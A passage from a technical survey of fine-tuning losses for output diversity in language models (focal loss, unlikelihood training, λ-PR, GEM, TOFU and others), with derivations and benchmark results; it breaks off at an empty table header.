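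Their loss, frequency-aware cross-entropy (FACE), multiplies each token's loss by a weight that depends on the token:

L = −w(a) log q(a), with w(a) = 1 − freq(a) / freq(most common token)

The weights are then rescaled to average 1. In the paper's preferred version, the frequencies come from the model's own replies, so the words the model already overuses get the smallest weights, and the most common word gets zero.

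If a context recurs and people continue it with token a in a share f(a) of cases, the weighted loss is lowest when the model's probability q(a) is proportional to w(a) × f(a), where w(a) is the token's weight. For example, if people choose a common word with weight 0.5 in 60% of cases and a rare word with weight 1 in the other 40%, the optimal probabilities are 43% and 57%. The weighting therefore moves the model away from the data by design, at every position where the common word is one of several possible continuations.

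Jiang and colleagues first trained with plain cross-entropy, then fine-tuned with the new loss. Training with the new loss from the start gave no consistent gain. They generated all replies with greedy decoding, and the figures are again for distinct word pairs and BLEU.

| Training | Film subtitles | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 8.6% / 7.34 | 17.7% / 8.77 |
| Cross-entropy, extra fine-tuning | 14.2% / 7.61 | 17.5% / 8.82 |
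| Frequency-aware cross-entropy | 20.5% / 8.03 | 24.2% / 8.33 |

Nearly half of the gain on subtitles came from the extra fine-tuning alone. Jiang and colleagues also chose when to stop training by the share of distinct words, which favours variety in every row of the results. On 1,000 Twitter conversations, judges preferred the frequency-aware model's replies 39% of the time and the baseline's 22%, with ties for the rest. The researchers acknowledged that training was less stable than with cross-entropy.

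*Empathetic Dialogue Generation via Sensitive Emotion Recognition and Sensible Knowledge Selection* (2022) adds the loss to ordinary cross-entropy to make a chatbot's replies more varied, giving it a weight of 1.5 and cross-entropy a weight of 1.

### Penalising named tokens

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, took aim at loops and overused words in longer texts. Their loss adds a second term to cross-entropy that pushes down a set C of unwanted tokens:

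L = −log q(w) − α × Σ_{c in C} log(1 − q(c))

At each position, C contains every token that has already appeared in the text, except the observed next token w. Earlier tokens approximate likely repeats with little computation, and they include many of the most common words.

With a single unwanted token c, a gradient step of size 1 lowers that token's logit by (1 + α) × q(c). The downward push on every other unobserved token is multiplied by 1 − α × q(c)/(1 − q(c)). Suppose the distribution is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, with token 3 observed, token 1 unwanted and α = 1. The logits then change by −0.80, −0.10, +0.93 and −0.03, compared with −0.40, −0.30, +0.80 and −0.10 under plain cross-entropy. The logit of token 2, a good alternative not marked as unwanted, falls only a third as much. It would rise if the unwanted token had a probability above 0.5.

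Repetition is often correct, however. In the Wikipedia text that Welleck and colleagues used, 49% of words had already appeared among the previous 128. Suppose a word from earlier in the text follows a given context half the time. Cross-entropy settles at 0.5 for it. With the penalty on that one word, the expected loss is lowest at

q = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 + α))

where f is the true frequency, and for f = 0.5 and α = 1 this is 0.33. The penalty therefore trades some accuracy about legitimate repeats for fewer loops.

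Penalising tokens during ordinary training does not address text the model writes itself, so Welleck and colleagues added a second stage. The model continues a 50-token opening by 100 tokens with greedy decoding, and the loss penalises each token that belongs to a phrase already used in the text. Half of the updates in this stage used this loss, and 1,500 updates were enough.

The model was a 16-layer Transformer trained on over 100 million words of Wikipedia. Repetition in the table is the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that duplicate earlier ones.

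| Training and decoding | Repetition | Distinct words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, greedy | 44.2% | 10,800 | 25.6 |
| Penalty on earlier tokens, greedy | 28.3% | 13,200 | 26.9 |
| Both stages, greedy | 5.8% | 15,400 | 26.7 |
| Both stages, beam search | 1.3% | 19,100 | 26.7 |
| People | 0.6% | 19,800 | – |

When both models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred the two-stage model to the baseline in 82% of comparisons. When the baseline used nucleus sampling, they preferred the two-stage model in 59% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred it to the same baseline in 83%. The second stage alone cut repetition in a pretrained GPT-2 model from 50.6% to 4.2%.

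Welleck and colleagues concluded that the likelihood objective itself was a primary cause of dull, repetitive text. Their results show that a different loss can repair greedy and beam-search output, but not that cross-entropy had learned the wrong distribution, since Holtzman and colleagues found that plain samples from GPT-2 looped no more often than human text. The penalty also works only within a single text, so a model could stop repeating phrases and still give every user the same story.

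*Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) combined unlikelihood training with reinforcement learning. *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) still presents unlikelihood training as a standard remedy for degenerate text.

### Focal loss

Frequency weights are the same wherever a word occurs, and the unlikelihood penalty needs a list of unwanted tokens. Another group of losses calculates the weight at each position from p, the probability the model currently gives the observed token.

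Focal loss is the best known. Computer-vision researchers developed it in 2017 for object detection, where easy examples vastly outnumber hard ones. Klypa and Cherednichenko tested it for fine-tuning, on the hypothesis that it would give rare patterns in the data more emphasis. The formula is

L = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

With γ = 0 it is cross-entropy. Differentiating with respect to p gives

dL/dp = γ(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p − (1 − p)^γ / p

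The derivative of cross-entropy is −1/p. Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which focal loss scales the gradient:

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

Both losses depend on the logits only through p, so the same factor applies to every logit.

| Probability of the observed token | g(p), γ = 1 | g(p), γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
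| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

At γ = 2, focal loss's gradient is largest relative to cross-entropy's when the observed token's probability p is near 0.1, so moderately surprising tokens get a slightly larger gradient than under cross-entropy and very surprising ones get about the same. At p = 0.9, the gradient is only 3% of cross-entropy's. Focal loss therefore slows the approach to a spike, but it has no optimum at finite logits because the loss is still zero only at p = 1.

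A weight of this kind changes the size of an update but not its direction. At a position where the training text has *coffee*, the logits of *tea* and a nonsensical token fall in the same ratio as under cross-entropy. Reweighting can reduce the drop in *tea*'s logit only by shrinking the whole update or by changing the balance between this example and others.

### λ-PR and the precision–recall trade-off

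*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) organised several such losses around two measures: precision, the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under a reference distribution, and recall, the share of the reference distribution that the model's outputs cover. Random text would have no recall, although it would be diverse by many other measures.

They found that three earlier reweighted losses all favour precision. GOLD, for example, weights each token by √p, so tokens the model already gives a high probability count most. After fine-tuning on a story-writing dataset, a 1-billion-parameter model had 99.3% precision and 0.2% recall with GOLD, compared with 81.4% precision and 8.9% recall with cross-entropy.

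Their λ-PR loss is designed for recall. For token l in a sequence of L tokens, the weight is

w = λ^((l−1)/L) × [1 if p ≤ δ, otherwise 0] × p / (κ + (1 − κ)p)

with the cut-off

δ = κ λ^(1/L) / (1 − (1 − κ) λ^(1/L))

κ replaces the original γ because γ here already stands for the exponent in focal loss. The last factor reduces the weight of tokens to which the model gives almost no probability, since some may be errors in the data. The cut-off drops every token that the model already predicts well enough. The remaining factor reduces the weight of later tokens; with λ = 0.1, these end up counting about a tenth as much as the first.

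The cut-off δ can be very low. With λ = 0.1 and κ = 0.00001, among the settings they used, it is 0.004 for a sequence of 1,000 tokens and 0.0004 for one of 100. Training ignores any observed token whose probability is above the cut-off. In the longer sequence, the weight is 0.91 at a probability of 0.0001 and 0.99 at 0.001, but zero at 0.01. Klypa and Cherednichenko criticise this shape because the weight rises up to the cut-off, so raising the cut-off to include a slightly more probable token gives that token the highest weight of all.

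Verine and colleagues compared the loss with cross-entropy on stories and on mathematics problems that a model solves by writing Python. For the mathematics problems, precision is the success rate of one attempt, and recall is how much 100 attempts raise that rate. Each cell gives precision, then recall, in percent.

| Task and model | Cross-entropy | λ-PR |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, Olmo-1B | 81.4 / 8.9 | 81.3 / 12.6 |
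| Stories, Llama-3.2-3B | 77.4 / 8.1 | 59.9 / 19.0 |
| Stories, Llama-3.1-8B (Alpaca) | 83.3 / 4.4 | 57.1 / 26.9 |
| Python, Olmo-1B | 42.0 / 36.6 | 6.4 / 48.1 |
| Python, Llama-3.1-8B (Alpaca) | 8.8 / 39.0 | 8.3 / 42.1 |

Recall rose in every row, but precision fell sharply for the larger story models. The recall gain in the fourth row needs careful interpretation because this kind of recall rises when the first attempt gets worse. Adding precision and recall gives the success rate over 100 attempts, which fell from 78.6% to 54.5% in the fourth row and rose from 47.8% to 50.4% in the last.

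A second loss from the same work, c-Div, weights each token by p^(1−α). GOLD is the case α = 0.5 and cross-entropy the case α = 1, while values above 1 put more weight on tokens the model finds unlikely. The balance between examples has a simple form here. If a context recurs and token a follows it in a share f(a) of cases, the pushes cancel when f(a) × w(q(a))/q(a) is the same for every token. For c-Div this gives

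q(a) proportional to f(a)^(1/α)

which is the data distribution at a temperature of α. Training to the optimum with α = 1.4 should thus resemble ordinary training followed by sampling at 1.4. The difference lies in tokens that never occur. The loss gives them nothing, whereas a higher sampling temperature inflates whatever probability the model has left on them. Verine and colleagues did find a small advantage. On the Python problems, c-Div at α = 1.4 had 21% precision and 50% recall without any change of temperature. Cross-entropy at its best temperature for recall, 1.6, had 20% and 47%. They add that these losses can be less stable in training.

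### Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a weight in the opposite direction

Wu, Zhou and colleagues proposed Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) in 2025. It multiplies each token's cross-entropy loss by the model's own probability for that token, treated as a constant during differentiation:

L = −p × log p, with the first p held fixed

The gradient of the Dynamic Fine-Tuning loss equals the gradient of −p, where p is the probability of the observed token. Training therefore maximises p, whereas cross-entropy training maximises its logarithm. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets 90% of the cross-entropy update, and one with 0.001 gets a thousandth of it. The model therefore learns mostly from tokens it already gives a fairly high probability. This helps if the unlikely tokens are noise, but if they are legitimate alternatives, the model barely learns them.

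For the recurring 60/40 choice, the expected loss is −(0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)), where q is the model's probability for the more common word. It keeps falling until q reaches 1, so the loss sharpens the model even when plentiful data show both words in use. Applying the balance condition to the other losses gives these end points:

| Loss | Weight on the update | Where a 60/40 choice settles |
|---|---|---|
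| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | p | 100/0 |
| GOLD | √p | 69/31 |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 60/40 |
| c-Div, α = 1.4 | p^(−0.4) | 57/43 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | g(p) | 54/46 |

λ-PR has no end point of its own here. Both words are far above its cut-off, so it would leave whatever split the model started with. Only cross-entropy reproduces the data. The others are deliberate distortions, useful if a developer thinks the data are noisy or expects training to end in an overly sharp distribution.

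### Why higher entropy did not raise pass@k

These losses can make a distribution flatter, and the usual reason for wanting that is to give repeated attempts or later reinforcement learning more to work with. *Diversity or Precision?* tested this in pretraining. Its weight on the observed token is

w = p^(1 − (1 − p)^β)

where β = 0 gives cross-entropy. The change is mild. At p = 0.5 the weight is 1.14 for β = −0.25 and 0.82 for β = 0.5. Negative values lowered the entropy of the trained models, and positive values kept it higher, while perplexity ended up about the same.

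The researchers trained models of several sizes on 500 billion tokens. They then trained three of the models on 100 billion more and applied reinforcement learning on mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, these three had better pass@k on mathematics and code with the low-entropy setting than with the high-entropy one. Results for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, were less clear. Its chance of solving a mathematics problem within 64 attempts was 31.5% at β = −0.25, 31.4% with cross-entropy and 32.0% at β = 0.5. On code, the figures were 28.8%, 28.8% and 26.9%.

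This is because pass@k depends on correctness as well as variety. Suppose that solving a problem takes one good choice of method followed by 100 routine tokens. A sharp model picks the right method 5% of the time and gets each routine token right with probability 0.999, so it succeeds 4.5% of the time in one attempt and 95% of the time in 64. A flatter model picks the right method twice as often but gets each routine token right with probability 0.97, so it succeeds only 0.5% of the time in one attempt and 26% of the time in 64. As with the entropy penalty, flattening the distribution at every position loses more on the routine tokens than it gains on the choice of method.

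Reinforcement learning did not reverse the ranking. In the 4- and 10-billion-parameter models, starting from low entropy led to higher average accuracy, majority-vote accuracy and pass@64 than starting from high entropy. The high-entropy models lost their entropy early in reinforcement learning, and their answers shortened sharply at the same time.

A separate setting, which left β at zero and gave a small negative reward to tokens outside the model's top 100, also did well. The researchers conclude that variety among the leading candidates is useful, but variety across the whole vocabulary is not. Their evidence comes from pretraining and tasks with checkable answers, and does not cover stories or advice, where a flatter distribution over words does less damage to correctness.

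### Matching whole outputs

All of these losses except the second stage of unlikelihood training score one token at a time, given preceding text written by a person or a teacher model. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), which compares passages that the model writes with the reference passage.

A frozen copy of the starting model turns each passage into a vector φ, made from its internal activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth. For a context c with reference y, the loss is the squared distance between the average vector of the model's own continuations and the vector of the reference:

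L = ‖ E[φ(ŷ)] − φ(y) ‖²

Averaged over the data, this equals the distance to the average vector of all the continuations people would write, plus a constant, so both have the same gradient.

Sampling tokens is not a differentiable operation, so Jelassi and colleagues use a reinforcement-learning update. The model writes n continuations, and continuation j earns the reward

r_j = 2 φ(ŷ_j) · φ(y) − (2/(n−1)) × Σ_{k≠j} φ(ŷ_j) · φ(ŷ_k)

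The first term rewards similarity to the reference, and the second penalises similarity to the model's other continuations. For a one-token continuation, if φ records which token occurred, the reward for token a, averaged over the data, is 2 × (f(a) − q(a)). This reward is positive for tokens the model underuses and negative for those it overuses, so the update stops when the model matches the frequencies in the data, which is also the optimum for cross-entropy.

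Feature matching is also limited by having only one response per prompt. In its basic form, each block of φ has length 1, so the average over continuations can equal the reference's vector only if every continuation has that same vector. If the model could treat a prompt separately, the best solution would have no variety in meaning, though the wording could still vary where the features stay the same. As with cross-entropy, variety has to come from learning across similar prompts.

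In practice the continuations were only 8 tokens long. The method samples many of them in parallel from different points of the same text, and rescales φ so that a few directions don't dominate. Developers can add a small amount of cross-entropy, and can also shrink the second term of the reward to get continuations that are closer to the reference and less varied.

Jelassi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with solutions. They compared EBFT with cross-entropy and with reinforcement learning that rewards programs for passing tests.

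| Method | One attempt | Within 16 attempts | Held-out cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Cross-entropy | 45.5% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.0% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| Feature matching | 51.0% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

Feature matching did as well as reinforcement learning on the first attempt without running any tests, and it reached a lower cross-entropy loss than cross-entropy training. Jelassi and colleagues attribute the lower loss to the rescaling, which makes the objective approximate a cross-entropy over whole sequences when the model is already close to the data. Feature matching also brought gains on raw code from GitHub, which has no tests to provide a reward. On programming languages absent from the training data, greedy accuracy was 50.6% for the base model, 46.5% after cross-entropy and 52.4% after feature matching. In translation,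 feature matching and cross-entropy tied when the best of 16 outputs counted.

These results are stronger evidence of better quality than of greater variety. Allowing 16 attempts instead of one raised the pass rate by 29 percentage points for the base model, 27 after cross-entropy and 26 after feature matching, so the improvement in pass@16 comes from better individual answers. The method is slower per update than ordinary fine-tuning, and the largest model tested had 7 billion parameters.

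In May 2026 an independent developer, rosmine, announced a method with a similar aim in *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*. Although also abbreviated DFT, the method is unrelated to Dynamic Fine-Tuning. It tries to match the distribution of a model's outputs to that of the training texts. After ordinary fine-tuning on 185,000 web documents, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model started three consecutive sentences with the same word in 53% of texts at a temperature of 0.7, compared with 17% of human texts. At a temperature of 1 this fell to 16%, but 36% of the texts contained stray non-English characters, compared with 0.1% of human texts. With Distribution Fine Tuning, 19% of texts had the repeated openings and 8% had stray characters. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers cannot tell what produces the improvement.

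## Training at a lower temperature than sampling: GEM and related losses

Reweighting a token's loss scales the whole update but doesn't change how it is divided among the alternative tokens. Li and colleagues proposed Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM), a loss that does change this division. A GEM update is a cross-entropy update computed at a lowered temperature, so it pushes down the alternatives the model rates highest relatively more and the unlikely ones less.

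### From two rules to a loss

Li and colleagues began with one rule for each of their complaints about cross-entropy. To avoid the all-to-one transfer, they proposed a sparse update, which moves logit value only from the model's top-ranked token to the observed token. This corrects only the model's most confident mistake. The rule alone doesn't help for long, because each time the top token falls, another takes its place, and eventually every alternative has lost probability. They therefore added a stopping rule, which ends the transfer as soon as the observed token is the most probable.

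In the earlier example, the distribution is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and token 3 is observed. Suppose logit moves to token 3 in very small steps. It comes from token 1 until tokens 1 and 2 are level, then from each of them alternately until token 3 is level with both. The process stops at about 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.10. Greedy decoding now picks token 3 by a narrow margin, and the effective number of choices has risen from 3.33 to 3.59, whereas ten steps of cross-entropy reduced it to 1.17.

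To get a version that suits neural networks, Li and colleagues replaced the hard choice of one source token with a controller distribution. They write it as q, but q already stands for the model's distribution here, so the controller is r:

r(a) = q(a)^(1/β) / Σ_b q(b)^(1/β)

This is the softmax of the logits divided by β, or in other words the model's own distribution at temperature β. The loss compares the log-probability of each token with that of the observed token w, and weights the comparison by the controller:

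L = Σₐ r(a) × [log q(a) − log q(w)], with r held constant during differentiation

The gradient on the logit of token a is r(a) − t(a), where t is the one-hot target. Cross-entropy has the same gradient with q in place of r. The table gives the first update of size 1 in the four-token example.

| Setting | Token 1 (0.4) | Token 2 (0.3) | Token 3, observed (0.2) | Token 4 (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
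| β = 1 (cross-entropy) | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.80 | −0.10 |
| β = 0.7 | −0.46 | −0.31 | +0.83 | −0.06 |
| β = 0 (sparse update) | −1.00 | 0 | +1.00 | 0 |

At β = 0.7, the value Li and colleagues used, token 4 loses about a third less than under cross-entropy, while token 1 loses more. GEM therefore protects the tail most, and at this step it narrows the gap between the leading alternatives and the tail faster than cross-entropy does.

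The effect is different when the observed token already leads. Suppose the model gives *coffee* 0.90, *tea* 0.05 and each of 50,000 unsuitable tokens one in a million, and the text contains *coffee*. Cross-entropy lowers the logit of *tea* by 0.05, and GEM lowers it by 0.016. GEM lowers the logit of each unsuitable token by about 0.3% of the cross-entropy amount, which was already negligible. Most of GEM's effect on variety comes from positions like this one, where it raises the leading token's logit less than cross-entropy does.

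The word "game" refers to two players, the model and the controller, with separate objectives. The model minimises L, and the controller maximises the average log-probability that the model gives to the controller's choices, plus β times the controller's entropy. The controller's optimal distribution has a closed form, the formula for r above, so training needs no second network, unlike the adversarial text generators in the *Texygen* comparison.

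In each training step, the network computes its logits as usual. The program divides a copy of them by β, applies the softmax to get r, and treats r as a constant. It then computes L and updates the weights. The only overhead is the memory for r, about 2 GB for a batch of four sequences of 2,048 tokens, while the rest of training can take over 100 GB.

GEM keeps teacher forcing and compares distributions one position at a time. Li and colleagues also tried having the model generate whole responses and comparing those with the data. Training failed after 80 steps, which had used more computation than a full pass over 60,000 examples with ordinary GEM. A pretrained model often repeats itself without ending its answer, so its samples were of little use for training.

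The code used in the experiments multiplies each term of the loss above by a sigmoid of 0.01 times the logit difference. This factor stays between 0.45 and 0.55 for differences between −20 and 20, so its effect is almost the same as halving the loss. Halving the loss makes little difference to the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps, so the theory for the loss without this factor should describe the experiments well.

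### Where GEM settles

Suppose a context recurs often enough to show the true distribution p of next tokens. The average gradient is r(a) − p(a), so it vanishes when r equals p. Since r is the model's distribution raised to the power 1/β and rescaled, the model itself ends up at

q(a) proportional to p(a)^β

For data with frequencies 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and β = 0.7, the model converges to probabilities of 0.36, 0.29, 0.22 and 0.13. With the same β, a 60/40 choice between two words becomes 57/43. The c-Div loss of Verine and colleagues converges to the same distribution when its α equals 1/β, although the model's distribution changes differently during training.

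Li and colleagues show that this end point also minimises a reverse KL divergence with a reward for entropy:

KL(q‖p) − γ × H(q), with γ = 1/β − 1

For β = 0.7, γ is 0.43. A theorem in *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains why a power of p appears. Among all distributions whose entropy exceeds that of p by at least a chosen amount, the closest to p in this direction of the KL divergence is p at a higher temperature. In the four-token case, the entropy rises from 1.28 to 1.33, and no other distribution with an entropy of 1.33 or more is as close to the data.

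So GEM has a well-defined target, a deliberately flattened version of the data distribution. Anyone who wants the model's variety to match people's, as Skobelev and colleagues do, would regard this flattening as a distortion when data are plentiful. It makes more sense as a correction for the narrowing that a small sample causes.

### The same gradient as cross-entropy at a temperature of β

Klypa and Cherednichenko proved a simpler description of the method. Take ordinary cross-entropy, but compute it from the logits divided by β, and multiply the result by β:

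L_β = −β × log r(w)

The derivative of −log r(w) with respect to the logit of token a is (r(a) − t(a))/β, because the softmax divides the logits by β. The factor β in front of the loss cancels the 1/β, leaving r(a) − t(a), the GEM gradient. In the four-token example, the loss is 0.40 for GEM and 1.24 for tempered cross-entropy, but their gradients with respect to the logits are the same. A developer can therefore implement GEM by changing one line of ordinary training code.

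The proof makes GEM look more like ordinary cross-entropy training. GEM trains the sharpened distribution r to fit the data, but users sample from the unsharpened q. If r matches the data, the logits of q are β times those cross-entropy training would have produced, so sampling from q at temperature 1 is the same as sampling from the cross-entropy model at temperature 1/β, or 1.43 for β = 0.7.

This holds for the tail as well. Suppose a converged cross-entropy model gives one token 0.95 and spreads the other 0.05 evenly over 50,000 unsuitable tokens. The corresponding GEM model would give those 50,000 tokens 77% of the probability. At convergence, then, GEM treats nonsensical tokens the same way as a higher sampling temperature does, although Li and colleagues argue that the two methods differ in kind because a higher temperature gives such tokens more probability while GEM only protects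 the probability already there.

Their stopping rule disappears too. When a context has a single observed continuation, the tempered loss is

L_β = β × log(1 + Σ_{b≠w} exp((u_b − u_w)/β))

where the u are logits. As with cross-entropy, no finite set of logits minimises it. Only the special case β = 0 has a true stopping point, and Li and colleagues leave its theory for later work, since the end point there is not unique. What GEM does provide is a slower approach. The logit gap grows like β log t and not like log t, where t is the number of steps. For the four-token example with free logits and a step size of 1, the observed token's probability rises as follows:

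| Steps on the same example | Cross-entropy | GEM, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.9992 | 0.993 |

GEM learns slightly faster than cross-entropy at first, because its gradient is larger on a token that is less likely than the alternatives, but it then becomes slower. After 1,000 steps, GEM leaves the alternatives nine times as much probability as cross-entropy does, but both runs are still moving toward putting all the probability on the same token.

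### Why early stopping matters

Klypa and Cherednichenko accept that the two methods share an optimum, but argue that fine-tuning stops well short of it because it is noisy and makes only a few passes over the data. GEM can therefore reach weights that no change of sampling temperature would reproduce.

A small calculation supports them, at least where the tail is concerned. Suppose the pretrained model gives *tea* 0.65, *coffee* 0.30 and 50,000 unsuitable tokens one in a million each, and the training text has *coffee*. Two steps of size 1 on free logits give these results:

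| Method | *coffee* | *tea* | Unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| GEM, β = 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Cross-entropy, sampled at 1.43 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

The equivalence holds only once training has converged. After a short run, unsuitable tokens still have the low logits they had from pretraining because GEM has not had time to flatten them, whereas raising the sampling temperature flattens them immediately. In the same example, GEM and cross-entropy barely differ at this stage, and GEM helps only at positions where training has made the observed token much more probable than the others.

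Experiments that changed only the sampling temperature support the same conclusion. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) measured how varied Qwen3-8B's play was in four variants of a game. After supervised fine-tuning, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the entropy of its play by only 0.088, and raising it to 1.3 added another 0.059. The gains were much larger before fine-tuning. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the conditional entropy of its training data. At that temperature, its outputs scored worse than the data on precision and on an external measure of likelihood, so matching the entropy did not make the outputs vary in the same way as the data.

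None of this tests GEM directly. A decisive test would compare a GEM model with a cross-entropy model sampled at a tuned, higher temperature. Li and colleagues defend GEM against this alternative by arguing about mechanisms, but their benchmarks sample both models at the same setting. The closest evidence comes from c-Div, which has the same end point as GEM and showed only a small advantage over a well-chosen temperature.

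### GEM on Llama-3.1-8B

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback for three epochs. They sampled at temperature 0.6, with top-k 50 and top-p 0.9. For chat, each model answered 805 questions from AlpacaEval. A reward model chose the best of 32 answers to each question and estimated how often it would beat GPT-4's.

| Measure | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
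| Average token entropy (nats) | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Chat win rate, one answer | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| Chat win rate, best of 32 | 47.3% | 50.4% |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| HumanEval, within 100 attempts | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| Grade-school mathematics, greedy | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| Grade-school mathematics, within 16 attempts | 88.8% | 91.1% |

Single answers were about as good with GEM as with cross-entropy, but GEM did better with repeated sampling, as one would expect if it preserves useful alternatives. It often needed about half as many samples to match cross-entropy. Weight decay and random noise added to the input embeddings left the entropy at 0.41 and 0.43, respectively, and hardly changed the HumanEval score.

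GEM also reduced the alignment tax, the loss of general ability that comes with fine-tuning. Across six standard tests, the average score fell by 1.5 points after cross-entropy training and by 0.3 after GEM. The GEM model's weights also moved less from their starting values. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that updates which preserve diversity also preserve knowledge, but a loss that pushes less on tokens that are already the most likely would move the weights less in any case.

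A sweep over β supports the theory. The best-of-32 win rate was 47.5% at β = 1, where GEM should coincide with cross-entropy, and rose to 48.3%, 49.4% and 50.4% at β = 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. At β = 0.6 it fell to 50.1%, and single answers got slightly worse. The win rates for β = 1 and plain cross-entropy differed by 0.2 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

Sampling both models at a temperature of 0.6 makes these gains hard to interpret. If both had converged, GEM with β = 0.7 sampled at 0.6 would have the same output distribution as cross-entropy sampled at 0.86. A temperature of 0.6 may have been too low for a cross-entropy model that gets 100 attempts.

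In the same work, Li and colleagues measured only a small loss of diversity from cross-entropy training. They gave the pretrained model five worked examples in the prompt and compared 32 answers to each of 100 questions. Self-BLEU was 26.4 for the pretrained model, 28.9 after cross-entropy and 24.6 after GEM. In Klypa and Cherednichenko's test, the same base model's Self-BLEU rose from 12.2 to 42.8 after cross-entropy training on UltraFeedback. Li and colleagues acknowledge that worked examples narrow the pretrained model's answers, which would make the measured loss of diversity smaller. The two tests also used different decoding settings and prompts, so the size of the problem that GEM addresses depends a good deal on how researchers set up the comparison.

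GEM also did better in further runs on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Results from other groups are mixed. In one replication on Llama-3.1-8B, described below, GEM raised the share of HumanEval problems solved within 100 attempts from 72.6% to 83.4%. But in *Beyond Distribution Matching* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GEM scored well below cross-entropy on mathematics and code after one epoch of training on Qwen3-4B.

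### TOFU: GEM with a focal weight

Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the loss of diversity to two causes. Fine-tuning erodes alternatives that the model learned in pretraining, which GEM counters, and it neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, which focal loss is meant to counter. Their Tempered Focal loss (TOFU) combines the two:

L = −g(q(w)) × β × log r(w), with g held constant during differentiation

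Here g is the factor by which focal loss scales the gradient of cross-entropy. They compute g from the model's actual probability and block gradients from flowing through it, so the resulting gradient is the GEM gradient times g. Applying the focal formula to the tempered probabilities would have made g depend on r(w). They expected this to put too much emphasis on very unlikely tokens, because tempering makes small probabilities even smaller.

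They use β = 0.8 and a focal exponent of 3. At these settings, g is 1.29 for an observed token with probability 0.1, 0.38 for one at 0.5 and 0.004 for one at 0.9. TOFU thus comes close to the stopping rule that GEM lost, because a token at 0.9 gets only a tiny upward push, which will hardly move it in a short fine-tuning run. However, TOFU distorts the probabilities more than GEM does where the data are plentiful. A recurring 60/40 choice settles at about 53/47, compared with 57/43 for GEM at β = 0.7. Klypa and Cherednichenko note that TOFU does not optimise any well-defined statistic and that their interpretation of it requires one-hot targets.

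The comparison covers five losses, using the same six models and two sets of prompts as the before-and-after test. The table shows results after training on Alpaca, averaged over the models.

| Model | Short Stories: Self-BLEU / quality | Small Prompts: Self-BLEU / quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 13.9 / 3.4 | 16.1 / 3.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 23.4 / 4.6 | 43.6 / 4.1 |
| Focal loss | 15.7 / 4.5 | 27.8 / 4.0 |
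| GEM | 13.2 / 4.4 | 25.9 / 4.0 |
| TOFU | 12.0 / 4.4 | 20.9 / 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 4.1 / 2.8 | 3.3 / 2.2 |

TOFU had the lowest overlap of any loss that kept the answers readable, for every model and both sets of prompts. Quality was 0.1 to 0.2 points lower than with cross-entropy. λ-PR, which ignores every observed token above a low cut-off, made the answers worse than those of the untuned models. Focal loss, GEM and TOFU ranked in the same order when three of the models wrote up to 256 or 512 tokens instead of 64.

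On both tests, focal loss alone removed more than half of the extra overlap that cross-entropy had added. It uses no tempering, so much of the benefit seems to come from training less on tokens that the model already predicts well. GEM also does this, but through a different mechanism.

The *NoveltyBench* results are less favorable. After training on UltraFeedback, the average number of distinct answers out of ten was 7.4 with cross-entropy, 9.0 with GEM and 9.1 with TOFU, but utility fell from 2.65 to 2.40 and 2.38, respectively. After training on Alpaca, distinct answers rose from 6.6 to 8.0 and 8.2, while utility rose only from 3.6 to 3.8 and 3.7. Utility scores vary so much between prompts that the differences in utility may be noise, so the answers became more diverse without clearly becoming more useful.

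The models also became less safe with GEM and TOFU. On a set of 100 malicious requests, Qwen-3-8B gave misaligned answers 54% of the time after cross-entropy training, 62% after GEM and 57% after TOFU. For Phi-4-14B, the rates were 49%, 57% and 52%. Scores on two tests of factual knowledge hardly changed with any loss except λ-PR.

### Mathematics and the sampling temperature

For mathematical reasoning, Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned three specialised models, two from the Qwen-2.5-Math family and one from DeepSeek, on 100,000 problems with worked solutions. Each model then made 16 attempts at every test problem. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once, followed by the success rate per attempt, both averaged over the three models.

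| Test | Cross-entropy | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
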